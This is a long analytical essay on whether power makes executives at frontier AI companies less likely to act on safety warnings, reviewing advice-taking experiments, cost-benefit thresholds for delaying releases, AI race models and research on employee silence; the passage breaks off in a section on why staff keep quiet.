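# Does decision-maker power reduce uptake of safety warnings about frontier AI?

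## What the question asks, and when ignoring a warning is a mistake

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies develop them, and before a release their staff and outside testers check whether the models could do serious harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Sometimes a tester warns that a planned release is too dangerous as it stands. The decision then rests with a few chief executives, founders, board members and, in some cases, senior government officials. The question is whether their power makes them less likely to act on such warnings, and if so, why.

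Most of the relevant evidence comes from outside AI. Psychologists have run experiments on power and advice, management researchers have studied why staff keep quiet, and accident investigators have traced what happened to warnings before disasters. Applying this evidence to AI companies requires fairly strict definitions, because "the boss ignored the warning" can describe several different events, including some in which the boss acted sensibly.

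### Warnings, uptake and two kinds of power

A warning is a statement by someone with relevant knowledge that a planned action carries a specific risk of harm. For example, "This model gives a novice working instructions, and our filter misses a third of the requests" is a warning, but "AI may be dangerous" is too general to count as one.

Uptake is a change in the decision, or in its safeguards, because of a warning. An executive who listens to a tester's warning and asks for a memo, but then releases the model on the original date with the original safeguards, has shown no uptake. A company that postpones a launch a week after a warning, but only because it lacks computing power, has also shown no uptake, though outsiders will often struggle to tell why it postponed.

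Structural power is actual control over money, jobs or decisions that others depend on. Felt power is a person's sense of having power. See, Morrison and colleagues (2011) explain in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* that older work in psychology treated power as control over resources, rewards and punishments, while later work also treats it as a state of mind that cues can switch on. A person can have one kind of power without the other. A founder may feel helpless in front of investors, and a student who has just written about a time of being in charge may briefly feel powerful without controlling anything. Most experiments manipulate felt power, but the question about AI companies concerns structural power, so the experimental results apply only if they also hold for structural power.

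### From tests to release

For example, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, lists in advance which abilities would signal danger in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model at the "High" threshold would significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" threshold would create a new kind of threat, and needs adequate safeguards while it is still in development.

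Staff then test the model. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, the routine tests measure stand-ins for dangerous ability, and a high score does not prove that the model has crossed a threshold. Experts also attack the model to find its faults, and outside evaluators may run slower, more expensive studies. The final decision on whether the model has crossed the threshold is a "holistic judgment". The company then estimates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. If that risk is too high, the company does not deploy the model without further safeguards. If it is acceptable, staff record why and under what conditions their reasoning would no longer hold.

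An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, management makes the final decisions. So a warning has to pass two judgements, one about what the tests mean and one, made by the people with the most power, about whether to accept the advice.

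OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that the company's Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model to do so, and therefore required stronger safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported in August that the company was rewriting its safety framework because its models were reaching levels that the framework had treated only as hypothetical. Other developers' policies differ in detail, but *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, lists shared features, including timetables for testing, conditions for halting development and some form of internal and external oversight.

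### How power could reduce uptake

The most direct way power could reduce uptake is by affecting the decision-maker's own judgement. Advice discounting means giving another person's judgement less weight than its accuracy deserves, and most people do it to some degree. Researchers measure how far someone listens by the weight on advice, which is how far they move from their first estimate towards the adviser's, as a share of the distance between the two. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it fully. See and colleagues argued that power makes discounting worse, because people who control resources depend less on others and so see less need for their input. Power also raises confidence, perhaps because people learn to associate powerful individuals with confident behaviour, and confident people take less advice. Since confidence tracks accuracy only weakly, some of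 that extra confidence will be overconfidence, which is more certainty in one's own judgement than its accuracy warrants.

See and colleagues' argument, and the experiments behind it, concern factual estimates with a known answer, such as the height of a waterfall. For these, averaging one's own guess with an adviser's usually reduces error, so ignoring the adviser is a measurable mistake. A warning about an unreleased model can't be checked against a known answer on the day of the decision. It also combines a factual estimate with a view about how much risk is tolerable, and See and colleagues point out that people respond differently to influence on facts and influence on attitudes. The theory may well apply to such warnings, but it isn't safe to assume so.

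Power can also reduce uptake without changing how the executive judges warnings. Staff who depend on a powerful person for pay and promotion may keep their doubts to themselves, or soften them a little at each level of management until the version that reaches the top describes a manageable issue. This counts as an effect of power only where fear or deference causes the silence, so a report that goes unread because an inbox is crowded does not count.

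Power may also have no effect on how people respond to warnings. Boards and investors may favour people who sound confident, and overconfident people may be more drawn to founding a company despite long odds. Leaders would then be worse than average at heeding warnings, but they would have been just as bad at it before they gained power.

These accounts lead to different predictions and remedies. If power alters judgement, the same person should give advice less weight after a promotion than before it, whereas selection implies no change. If the problem is silence, leaders should respond normally once they receive the full warning. In that case, requiring the chief executive to hear the safety team does little good if the team is afraid to speak.

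Even if power has no effect, commercial incentives or poor warnings could explain why decision-makers ignore warnings. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote as chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic that a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives" can make AI's risks more acute. Anyone in the same job, humble or arrogant, would face the same revenue targets and competitors. If the warnings are poor, because testers object to every launch or rely on weak evidence, a careful outsider with no stake in the company would often release too. Incentives are especially hard to separate from power because the two tend to go together. For example, a founder who controls the vote usually owns a large share of the profits.

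There is also a respectable case that power increases uptake. See and colleagues set out a psychological argument for this before rejecting it. Powerful people attend more closely to information that serves their goals, so they might use more advice when it would make them more accurate. They conceded that earlier research was "not fully conclusive" on the direction of the effect. The practical argument is perhaps stronger. Uptake requires changing a decision, and only people with some structural power can do that. A product manager who believes a warning may lack the authority to move a launch date, or may lose a bonus by trying, while a chief executive with secure control can absorb the cost and embarrassment of a delay.

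### When delay is the right answer

None of this shows that a low rate of uptake is bad, because that depends on whether the warnings deserved action. A simple standard is that delay is justified if the probability of harm times the loss from that harm exceeds the loss from delay.

Meteorologists use this rule to decide when to warn of a storm. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) illustrates it with Aesop's shepherd boy. If six villagers run up the hill, they each lose an hour's work, worth $60 in total. A wolf would kill three sheep worth $600, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%.

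Suppose a company is about to release a model that, before anyone has raised a concern, has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident. The accident would cost $2bn, and a delay long enough to fix the fault would cost $50m, so the threshold for delaying is a 2.5% chance of an accident. With no further information, the company should release the model. Then the test team warns against the release. The team objects to 80% of models that would cause an accident (its hit rate) and to 20% of models that would not (its false-alarm rate).

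Of 1,000 such releases, ten would end in an accident, and the team would object to eight of them. It would also object to 198 of the 990 safe releases, so only eight of its 206 warnings, or 3.9%, would be right. The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. It is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, and it measures how diagnostic a warning is. Here the ratio is 4, so a warning raises the odds of an accident from 1 to 99 to 4 to 99. Since 3.9% is above the 2.5% threshold, the company should delay. The expected loss from releasing is about $78m, compared with $50m from waiting.

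Someone who follows this rule will look foolish most of the time, because 198 of the 206 delays turn out to have been unnecessary. The delays are still worth it, since together they cost $10.3bn and prevent eight accidents that would have cost $16bn. So "we have heard this before and nothing happened" is weak evidence against a warner, though busy executives understandably find it persuasive.

There are at least three ways to arrive at release instead.

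| Case | Probability of harm after the warning | Threshold for delay | Choice | Right for everyone affected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning taken at its true strength | 3.9% | 2.5% | Delay | Yes |
| Executive treats the warning as half as diagnostic (likelihood ratio 2) | 2.0% | 2.5% | Release | No |
| Company bears only half the loss | 3.9% | 5% | Release | No, though it pays the company |
| The team's real false-alarm rate is 40% | 2.0% | 2.5% | Release | Yes |

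The executive who halves the likelihood ratio underrates a good adviser, which is advice discounting. Where the company bears only half the loss, the executive believes the warning but releases anyway, because $1bn of the damage would fall on other people. That is an incentive problem, and humility would not fix it. If the real false-alarm rate is 40%, the team would raise 404 warnings per 1,000 releases to catch the same eight accidents. Heeding them all would cost $20.2bn to save $16bn, so releasing is correct. In all three cases, an observer sees the team warn and the executive go ahead.

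Telling these cases apart requires knowing the adviser's track record and the decision-maker's private stake, which outsiders seldom do. In frontier AI, even insiders may lack the track record, since there are few past disasters against which to score anyone's warnings. A lower starting estimate makes the cases even harder to distinguish. An executive who began at 0.5% and gave the warning its full weight would also end at 2.0%, and that low starting estimate could reflect either overconfidence in the product or better knowledge of it. The essay *When should the fire alarm go off* makes the general point that a person can faithfully maximise expected value and still choose a bad threshold by misjudging the costs, the background risk or the reliability of the signal.

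The size of the loss matters most in this calculation. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If the loss is $200bn and delay still costs $50m, the threshold for delay falls to 0.025%, so the 1% starting estimate would justify delay even without a tester's warning. Most of a loss that large would also fall on people outside the company, because the company cannot lose more than it owns. Incentives alone could therefore produce low uptake of warnings about the gravest risks.

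Other simplifications in the rule have the opposite effect. One is that delay removes the risk completely. If the extra weeks would remove only half of it, the threshold doubles to 5% and the company in the example should release. Another is that the choice is all or nothing, when uptake can also mean changing the safeguards. A $10m filter that halved the risk would be worth buying even at 2.0%, because it would save about $20m in expected losses. So an executive who is right to refuse a delay may still be making a mistake by changing nothing.

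Listeners' tolerance for false alarms also affects when it is best to warn them. In Roulston and Smith's model, the share of people who comply falls as false alarms become more common. In the simplest version, where the cost of acting is tiny compared with the loss, the best policy is to warn only when the probability is above about 58%, close to the 60% threshold that the UK's Met Office used for its early warnings of severe weather. A safety team that reasons in the same way will save its objections for near-certain dangers. Even if nobody is afraid to speak, the team will then not mention the 4% risks that still justify delay in the example.

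### How a race changes the costs

Competition affects both what a company loses by waiting and how much harm waiting prevents. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that delays loses market position as well as revenue. If a rival would use the pause to win customers worth another $50m, the threshold in the example rises from 2.5% to 5%, and the 3.9% warning no longer justifies waiting from the company's point of view. Waiting may also prevent less harm if a competitor is about to release something equally dangerous. The Decoder reported that, under OpenAI's policy, the company may adjust its requirements if another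 provider releases a high-risk model.

The formal argument goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, meaning how much the team minds losing.

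Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than a rival's win. But it also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of *s* = µ/(*en*), capped at 1. For two teams with full enmity (*e* = 1) and µ = 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams mind losing half as much (*e* = 0.5), the chance of disaster drops to zero.

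Every team in this model knows exactly how much danger it is accepting, and none is overconfident or ignores advice, yet safety still falls. We would therefore expect low uptake of warnings in a race even from leaders whom power has not affected. Some behavioural evidence supports this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that, in a game imitating such a race, players who trailed were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and that players also responded to their opponent's last move.

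The model is very simple, and later work supports some of its results better than others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews recent successors. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting an industry into more firms shifts its resources towards speed, which is consistent with the result about the number of teams. The results on information conflict. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge of capabilities increases the risk, from 50% to 67% in the two-team case above, whether teams know only their own capability or everyone's. Fudenberg and Koh, who study two firms choosing how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster, find instead that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

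Another assumption of the model is that safety only slows a team down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, disputes this from experience, claiming that responsible practices attract recruits and that competitors then copy those practices. Amodei has an obvious interest in that claim, but also grants that the race to the bottom is "very real" and that a leading company speeds up the whole field. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes further and rejects the premise that racing is the best reply whatever the other side does. It argues that the benefits of winning may be smaller than racers suppose, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

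If that is right, the harm from delay is partly a matter of opinion, and executives can misjudge it just as they can misjudge the risk. An executive who overestimates the harm from a six-week delay, and dismisses colleagues who say so, is discounting advice about the race, even while accepting the safety team's estimate of the danger.

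## Experiments on power and advice

Most experiments on advice use a set-up called the judge-adviser system. A participant, the judge, estimates some quantity, such as the value of the coins in a jar. The judge then sees another person's estimate and may revise the first answer. The weight on advice follows from the three numbers:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (adviser's estimate − first estimate)

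See and colleagues found that people they had led to feel powerful gave advice an average weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for people they had led to feel powerless. The weight is the fraction of the distance a person moves from their first guess towards the adviser's estimate. For example, if a judge first guesses that a jar holds $100 and the adviser estimates $200, a weight of 0.19 gives a final estimate of $119, and a weight of 0.28 gives $128. If the adviser is right, those estimates are off by $81 and $72. A judge who split the difference would have said $150 and been off by $50.

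Averaging the two guesses is a good rule when the judge has no reason to think either person is better informed, but most people stay closer to their own guess. Across 129 datasets from such experiments, covering 17,296 people, the average weight given to advice was 39%. It was 48% for advisers whom the experimenters presented as good, 37% for those they described neutrally and 32% for those they presented as poor. The last two figures are too close to count as different, so people seem to treat an unknown adviser much like a bad one. That is discouraging for a safety team with no track record. Any effect of power is in addition to this ordinary discounting.

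### What feeling powerful does

The weights of 0.19 and 0.28 come from an experiment with 254 adults recruited online. They guessed the value of the coins in three jars, then wrote for about two minutes. One group described a time when they had power over others, another described a time when they lacked it, and a control group listed their recent meals. Psychologists use this method, called power priming, to produce a feeling of power. Participants then saw a peer's estimates, which were the correct values rounded to the nearest dollar. The control group gave the peer's estimates a weight of 0.26, close to the low-power group's 0.28 and well above the high-power group's 0.19. The high-power group had no better reason to stick to its first guesses, which were no more accurate than the low-power group's.

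The control group matters because comparing high power only with low power cannot show whether power makes people less open to advice or powerlessness makes them unusually keen on it. Schaerer and colleagues have asked whether low power drives many of the effects that psychologists attribute to high power. Low power did not drive the effect in the coin-jar experiment, since only the high-power group differed from the control group.

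Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking*, found that both high and low power affected how people used advice. They asked 107 students to guess people's weight from photographs and paid $1 for each guess within ten pounds of the truth. Students who had written about having power ignored the advice in 65.6% of their judgements, compared with 34.2% for the control group and 25.7% for the low-power group. Both the high-power and low-power groups differed significantly from the control group in the average weight they gave to advice, the low-power group more clearly. (Researchers usually call a result significant if *p*, the probability of a result at least that extreme when there is no real effect, is below 0.05.) Only the effect of high power matters for the question about chief executives, and high power had an effect in both experiments.

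Using less advice is a mistake only if it makes the final answers worse. Most of these experiments can't test that, because the advice was always accurate, so anyone who used more of it was bound to do better. See and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which the advice came from earlier participants and varied in quality. As before, participants wrote about having or lacking power, and then the 126 undergraduates estimated the tuition fees of seven American universities. The high-power group gave the advice a weight of 0.19, and the low-power group gave it 0.25.

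The high-power group's final estimates were wrong by $10,015 on average, and the low-power group's by $8,748. The paper's discussion calls this difference significant, but its *p* was 0.086, so by the usual standard it is not. A better test is how much each group would have reduced its error by averaging each guess with the adviser's, since this allows for the luck of starting with a good guess or drawing a good adviser. Averaging would have reduced the high-power group's error by $1,542, to $8,473, and the low-power group's by $498, to $8,250. The difference between these reductions was significant (*p* = 0.013), although one group had only 58 students and the other 68.

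### Confidence and rivalry

See and colleagues argue that power works mainly by raising confidence. In the tuition experiment, they asked students how many of their seven estimates fell within $2,000 of the truth. Both groups overestimated the number, low-power students by 2.1 and high-power students by 2.8.

The researchers tested whether confidence explains power's effect on the use of advice by checking how much the effect shrank when they controlled for confidence. In the tuition experiment, it fell by about half and was no longer significant. It also fell by about half in a smaller study, in which 63 undergraduates did a similar task without any priming and rated how much power they usually had in their relationships. In the coin-jar experiment, it fell by only about an eighth and stayed significant. Mood and the habit of considering other people's point of view explained none of the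 effect. Confidence probably explains part of it, but the researchers didn't change confidence on its own to test whether that changed people's use of advice.

Random assignment rules out the possibility that the high-power groups were more confident to begin with. Outside the laboratory, though, the same pattern could arise if companies tend to choose confident people as leaders.

Tost and colleagues proposed a further mechanism specific to expert advisers. An adviser who knows more than the decision-maker also has a kind of power. A decision-maker who feels powerful may take this as a challenge, become competitive and grow more confident. They would then give experts' advice no more weight than novices'.

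In the first of three experiments, 132 students estimated the value of coin jars, with advice either from someone who had done ten practice rounds with feedback or from someone who had not. In the second, 199 students guessed people's weight, with advice from someone who had ranked either in the top 5% or in the middle of an earlier group. In the third, 202 adults first wrote about having power, then did the same guessing task with the same advisers. Half were told they would later compete against their adviser, and half that they would work together.

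| Share of judgements in which people ignored the advice completely | Less expert adviser | More expert adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Coin jars, low power | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| Coin jars, high power | 67.7% | 75.5% |
| Body weight, low power | 31.0% | 6.7% |
| Body weight, high power | 53.3% | 56.0% |
| Body weight, high power, expecting to compete | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| Body weight, high power, expecting to cooperate | 36.0% | 15.1% |

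Low-power participants listened more to the better adviser, while high-power participants made almost no distinction unless they expected to cooperate. The effect of power on the response to expertise was just short of statistical significance in the coin-jar experiment (*p* = 0.056) and clearly significant in the second experiment.

This would be a problem for AI companies, where the people who test a model usually know more about its dangers than the executive who decides whether to release it. Hiring better testers would then do little to increase uptake of their warnings.

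The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the pattern. In the second experiment, Tost and colleagues measured competitive feelings only after people had given their final answers, so rejecting the expert's advice may have caused those feelings rather than resulted from them. In the third, everyone received the high-power prime. Without a low-power or control group, it can't rule out that the prospect of cooperation makes people listen more to experts whether or not they are powerful.

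### How reliable are these findings?

Both sets of experiments found an effect in the same direction, but its size differed greatly. In Tost and colleagues' coin-jar experiment, the high-power group gave advice a weight of 0.14 and the low-power group 0.63. That gap of 0.49 is surprisingly large for an exercise that involved writing four or five sentences. See and colleagues found a gap of only 0.09, less than a fifth as large, with the same kind of task and nearly the same writing exercise. The samples differed, and Tost and colleagues paid for accuracy, which may have made the low-power students pay more attention to the advice, but the high-power students had the same incentive.

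There is also a question about the data, because one of the three authors is Francesca Gino, formerly a prominent researcher on honesty and decision-making at Harvard University. In June 2023, after an 18-month investigation, Harvard placed Gino on leave and requested the retraction of four other articles because of concerns about data tampering. Gino has denied wrongdoing and sued the university. *About 'Many Co-Authors'* (Bazerman, Minson and colleagues) describes how six of Gino's co-authors then tried to establish where the data in 138 papers came from. They asked 143 co-authors whether Gino had been involved in collecting the data for each study, and whether they themselves had ever had access to the raw data. The replies appear on the Many Co-Authors website with a warning that nobody has vetted them.

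Tost and colleagues thank research centres at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina, "where the studies were conducted", but do not name the people who collected the data. None of this shows that anything is wrong with their results, but it is a reason to give them, especially the claim that powerful people disregard expertise, less weight than results that other researchers have reproduced. The basic finding that feeling powerful makes people use advice less doesn't depend on Gino's work, since she did not co-write See and colleagues' paper.

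Both papers depend on power priming, which has problems of its own. Someone who has just written about being in charge may work out that the experiment is about power and behave as they think a powerful person should, which would be a demand effect. In *The problem of demand effects in power studies*, Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2021) measured how easily this could arise, using 1,632 people recruited online. Some did the usual exercise of writing about having or lacking power. Others did a task that gave some of them a little structural power. An allocator divided five lottery tickets among five strangers, while an observer watched and had no say.

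Near the end, participants tried to identify the hypothesis that power increases risk-taking. After priming, 39% got it right, compared with 20% in the lottery-ticket groups. Asking participants how powerful they felt, a common check that priming has worked, also made them more likely to guess the hypothesis when the question came before the measure of behaviour. With both the priming and this early question, 46% guessed correctly, compared with 7% with neither. These figures are probably upper bounds, since participants chose from a list and could earn a small bonus. Far fewer gave the hypothesis when the researchers simply asked what the study was about.

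Khademi and colleagues also measured risk-taking. People in the high-power groups described themselves as about 4% more willing to take risks, but they could give the expected answer to that question without losing money. Power had no significant effect on either of two tasks with money at stake. In one, participants earned more by inflating a virtual balloon but lost the money from that round if it burst. In the other, they chose between a lottery and a series of guaranteed payments.

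It is debatable how much this undermines the advice experiments. The idea that bosses don't listen is at least as familiar as the idea that they take risks, so participants could easily have guessed what the researchers expected. But See and colleagues and Tost and colleagues asked about felt power only after people had given their final estimates, which avoids one of the two problems. Tost and colleagues also presented the writing exercise as a separate study, and participants who tried to please the experimenter by ignoring good advice lost money. Khademi and colleagues compared methods across experiments and found no strong sign that those that gave away the hypothesis produced larger effects of power. Demand effects are a plausible explanation for some of the results on advice, but nobody has shown that they explain all of them.

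The lottery-ticket experiment measured risk-taking rather than use of advice, and it gave allocators very little power, so it does not show that structural power is harmless. Each ticket had a one-in-ten chance of winning a dollar, and the tickets an allocator controlled were worth an expected 50 cents in total. Even so, allocators in a preliminary test rated their felt power at 5.2 out of 7, about the same as people who had written about a memory of being in charge. If control over 50 cents can produce that rating, a high score on such a scale is weak evidence of what it is like to run a company.

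Lammers and colleagues defend priming by arguing that it works when people can easily recall a suitable memory and fails when they struggle to find one. That could explain some failed replications without implying that the original effects were false. It would also suggest that the method suits people with plenty of experience of power better than it suits students. But if ease of recall varies, two laboratories running the same exercise may create different amounts of felt power, which makes it difficult to estimate the effect of any given amount.

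### People who hold power at work

Studies of people with jobs avoid priming but have other difficulties. See and colleagues surveyed 208 people who were about to start a business degree, most of them still working full-time. On average, they were 28 years old and managed seven people. They rated their own power, including their say over pay, hiring and firing. About four co-workers of each participant, excluding bosses and subordinates, then rated how open the participant was to reconsidering decisions and how much he or she took colleagues' opinions into account.

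The raw correlation between power and these ratings was −0.09, which is not significant and accounts for less than 1% of the variation. It became significant (*p* = 0.03) only after the researchers adjusted for gender, how long the co-workers had known the person, and whether they considered the person a good leader. The leadership adjustment is the most debatable. The researchers included it because people who like a colleague may rate everything about that colleague highly, which would hide the effect of power. But co-workers may consider someone a good leader partly because that person takes advice, in which case the adjustment removes part of what the study was trying to measure. The survey is therefore only weak evidence of a small effect of power among junior and middle managers.

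The average may also hide large differences between people. De Wit, Scheepers and colleagues (2017), in *Whether Power Holders Construe Their Power as Responsibility or Opportunity*, asked 49 supervisors in Australia, Malaysia and Israel whether they saw their power mainly as an opportunity or a responsibility. Their subordinates rated how readily they took advice. Overall, supervisors who felt more powerful took neither more nor less advice than others. Feeling more powerful was associated with taking less advice among supervisors who saw their power as an opportunity, but made no difference among those who saw it as a responsibility.

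An interaction like this can easily arise by chance in a sample of 49 people, particularly with many control variables. Selfishness might also explain both why some supervisors think of power as an opportunity and why they ignore their staff. De Wit and colleagues therefore ran two experiments. One recruited 217 people with powerful positions at work in Chile and the Netherlands and asked them to estimate the price of a luxury holiday, a set of office furniture and an American business degree. Before seeing an expert's estimates, they wrote about a time when their power had felt like a responsibility, a time when it had given them opportunities, or their last working day. The other experiment gave participants a powerful role in the laboratory and framed it as either a responsibility or an opportunity. Across the three studies, people who thought of their power as a responsibility took more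 advice, whether it came from subordinates, experts or a less powerful teammate.

The managers apparently took more advice because they saw it as more valuable, and reduced confidence did not explain the effect. Confidence therefore seems less central than See and colleagues suggested in explaining why some powerful people listen and others do not. Persuading executives that release decisions are a duty to the public might also make them more receptive to warnings without making them less self-assured. But the groups differed only in a few minutes of writing about power, and most of the managers' experience of power was the same in every group. The objections to priming also apply here.

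Neither workplace survey measured uptake directly, since someone can be "open to reconsidering" a decision without changing it. Such ratings could also miss how someone responds to the rare piece of advice that would require a major sacrifice, which is the response that matters most in a safety decision.

### From tuition fees to a launch decision

In a tuition-fee experiment, unlike in a real company, participants have no revenue targets, they always receive the full advice, and the researchers know how accurate it is. So commercial incentives, blocked warnings and weak warnings can't explain why the high-power group changed its estimates less. If the result is not a demand effect, it shows that feeling powerful can by itself reduce the use of advice.

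The effect of a difference this size on a launch decision is less clear. A judge can move 19% of the way towards an adviser's estimate, but an executive has to choose whether or not to postpone a launch. See and colleagues pointed out that they had not tested yes-or-no decisions. In such decisions, giving advice less weight matters only if it changes the choice.

The company in the earlier example should delay its model if the chance of a serious accident exceeds 2.5%. The chief executive starts at 1%, and the safety team puts the chance at 8%. If people combine probabilities the way participants combined dollar amounts, an executive with the control group's weight of 0.26 ends at 2.8% and delays, while one with the high-power group's weight of 0.19 ends at 2.3% and releases. The first executive delays whenever the team's estimate is above about 6.8%, and the second whenever it is above about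 8.9%. So a modest difference in weight can change the decision, but only when the team's estimate falls between those two figures.

On these numbers, the discounting that everyone does matters about as much as power. An executive who gave the safety team's estimate the same weight as their own would delay whenever the team's estimate was above 4%. Giving it only the weight that the control group gave advice raises that threshold by 2.8 percentage points, and power adds another 2.1. If Tost and colleagues' figure of 0.14 for the high-power group is closer to the truth, a powerful executive's threshold rises to 11.7%, and power becomes a much more serious problem.

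Other differences between these experiments and company decisions could make the effect larger or smaller. The participants had no stake in whether a university charged $30,000 or $40,000, whereas a chief executive who has promised investors a launch badly wants the safety team to be wrong. See and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that power might do more harm when someone has publicly committed to a first judgement, which resembles announcing a release date, and less when the advice comes before the person has formed a view. Whether companies can use the timing of advice to raise uptake depends partly on procedures, which other fields have tried out.

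Safety advisers may benefit from the uncertainty of their subject. In the pooled experiments, when people knew nothing about the adviser's quality, they gave 55% weight to advice on subjective or uncertain matters and only 35% to advice on matters with a definite answer. The risk from an unreleased model is very uncertain, so executives might listen to a safety team more than students listen to a stranger's guess about tuition fees. But the uncertain questions included ratings of service providers, where people may defer to others because they have only opinions to go on. Executives may see the safety of their own company's product differently.

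The relationship between judge and adviser in these experiments also differs from the one inside a company. In 111 of the 129 samples, the two interacted only through a computer, and in most experiments they were strangers. A chief executive may have worked with the head of safety for years, can ask what an estimate is based on, and can get a second opinion. These all give good advice a better chance, but they also give the executive more ways to dismiss it, for example by remembering the last warning that came to nothing. See and colleagues noted that they had not studied judges and advisers of unequal status, which is normal inside a company.

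That inequality also affects what the adviser is willing to say. An anonymous student estimating a tuition fee has no reason to soften the number for a powerful judge, and the judge cannot interrupt. In *When Power Makes Others Speechless*, Tost, Gino and Larrick found that formal leaders who feel powerful tend to dominate the conversation, so their teams communicate less.

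## Whether warnings reach the top

A chief executive who would have weighed a warning fairly may never receive it, or may receive only a toned-down version.

Toning down a warning can be enough to change a decision. Suppose the safety team in the earlier example puts the chance of an accident at 8%, and three managers in turn each cut the figure by a quarter because they want to sound measured. The chief executive hears 3.4%. If the executive starts at 1% and gives the two figures equal weight, the resulting estimate is 2.2%, below the 2.5% threshold for delay, and the model is released. With the original figure, the estimate would have been 4.5% and the executive would have delayed. To an outside observer, this looks the same as the executive ignoring the safety team.

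Some filtering of warnings is useful, because no chief executive can read every test result, and a manager who holds back weak objections spares the company needless delays. Filtering does harm when managers pass on only what they think the boss wants to hear.

### Leaders who do most of the talking

Tost and colleagues tested whether teams share less information when their leader feels powerful. In their first experiment, 106 students in 20 teams played an 80-minute simulation of climbing Everest. Each member held different information, such as the weather or the state of the supplies, and the team had to pool it to decide whether to keep climbing. The day before, some leaders had written about a time when they had power over someone.

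Team members estimated that high-power leaders did 33% of the talking and that the other leaders did 19%, about an equal share for one person in a team of five. They also rated the high-power leaders as less open to ideas. Teams with a high-power leader reached 59% of their goals, and the other teams reached 76%.

The second experiment separated felt power from formal position. Forty-eight teams of three tried to solve a murder mystery. Each person had the same 45 clues plus two or three that nobody else had, and a team could reliably identify the murderer only by sharing these extra clues. One member of each team wrote about either having power or shopping for groceries. In half the conditions, that person also wore a name tag reading "LEADER".

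When the leader wore a name tag, nine of the 12 teams whose leader had written about groceries named the right suspect, compared with three of the 12 whose leader had written about power. Members learned an average of 5.4 of the eight unshared clues in the grocery teams and 4.2 in the power teams. Without the name tag, between 55% and 62% of teams solved the mystery, whichever task the person had done. Teammates found people who had written about power slightly more domineering with or without the tag, but apparently gave way to them only when they were officially in charge. Team members' silence therefore seems to depend on their own deference as well as on the leader's behaviour, and people defer much more to a chief executive than to a student with a name tag.

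The third experiment tested a remedy. Teams of four had to choose a finance chief, and the best candidate looked bad until members combined what they knew. None of the nine teams whose leader had written about power chose that candidate, compared with five of the nine other teams. But when the leader's instructions also said that every member had something unique to contribute, about half the teams chose the best candidate, whether or not the leader had written about power.

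A three-sentence reminder would be an easy remedy, but these experiments were small. The relevant sample size is the number of teams, which was only nine to 12 in most of these comparisons. The reminder's effect on team success was also not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). Demand effects are a particular concern in the first experiment, because the high-power leaders also wrote about how their memory of power could inform their strategy with the team, which comes close to telling them to take charge. Members rated their leaders after the climb, so those who had done badly may have blamed the leader. The doubts about Gino's data apply here too, and none of the leaders controlled anyone's pay or job.

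### Managers who feel inadequate

Leaders who lack confidence may also discourage staff from speaking up, so they are not necessarily safer than leaders who dominate because they feel powerful. In a field study reported in *Managing to Stay in the Dark* (Fast, Burris and Bartel, 2014), managers who doubted that they could meet the demands of their job asked staff for input less often, and their staff spoke up less. An unhelpful team could also make a manager feel inadequate, so the researchers ran an experiment in which they made some participants feel less competent as managers. These participants asked for fewer suggestions, thought less of an employee who offered one and were less willing to act on it. Defensiveness about their own competence explained the effect.

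Fast, Burris and Bartel's result is compatible with See and colleagues' finding that confidence reduces the use of advice. Their study concerned people's belief that they can do their job well, while See and colleagues measured certainty about an answer. An executive can be sure that a model is safe and still doubt their ability as a manager. They would then ask for few warnings and discount the ones that arrived.

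The managers in the second group held powerful positions but did not feel capable in them, so a programme that only tried to make executives humbler could backfire. The most defensive person in the reporting chain may not be the chief executive. A newly promoted product head, for example, may take a tester's objection as criticism of their own work and leave it out of the launch memo.

### Why staff keep quiet

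Most research on employee silence relies on employees' own accounts. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, and 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason, which 30% gave, was fear of a bad label, such as troublemaker or complainer. A quarter thought speaking up would achieve nothing, and slightly fewer feared punishment.

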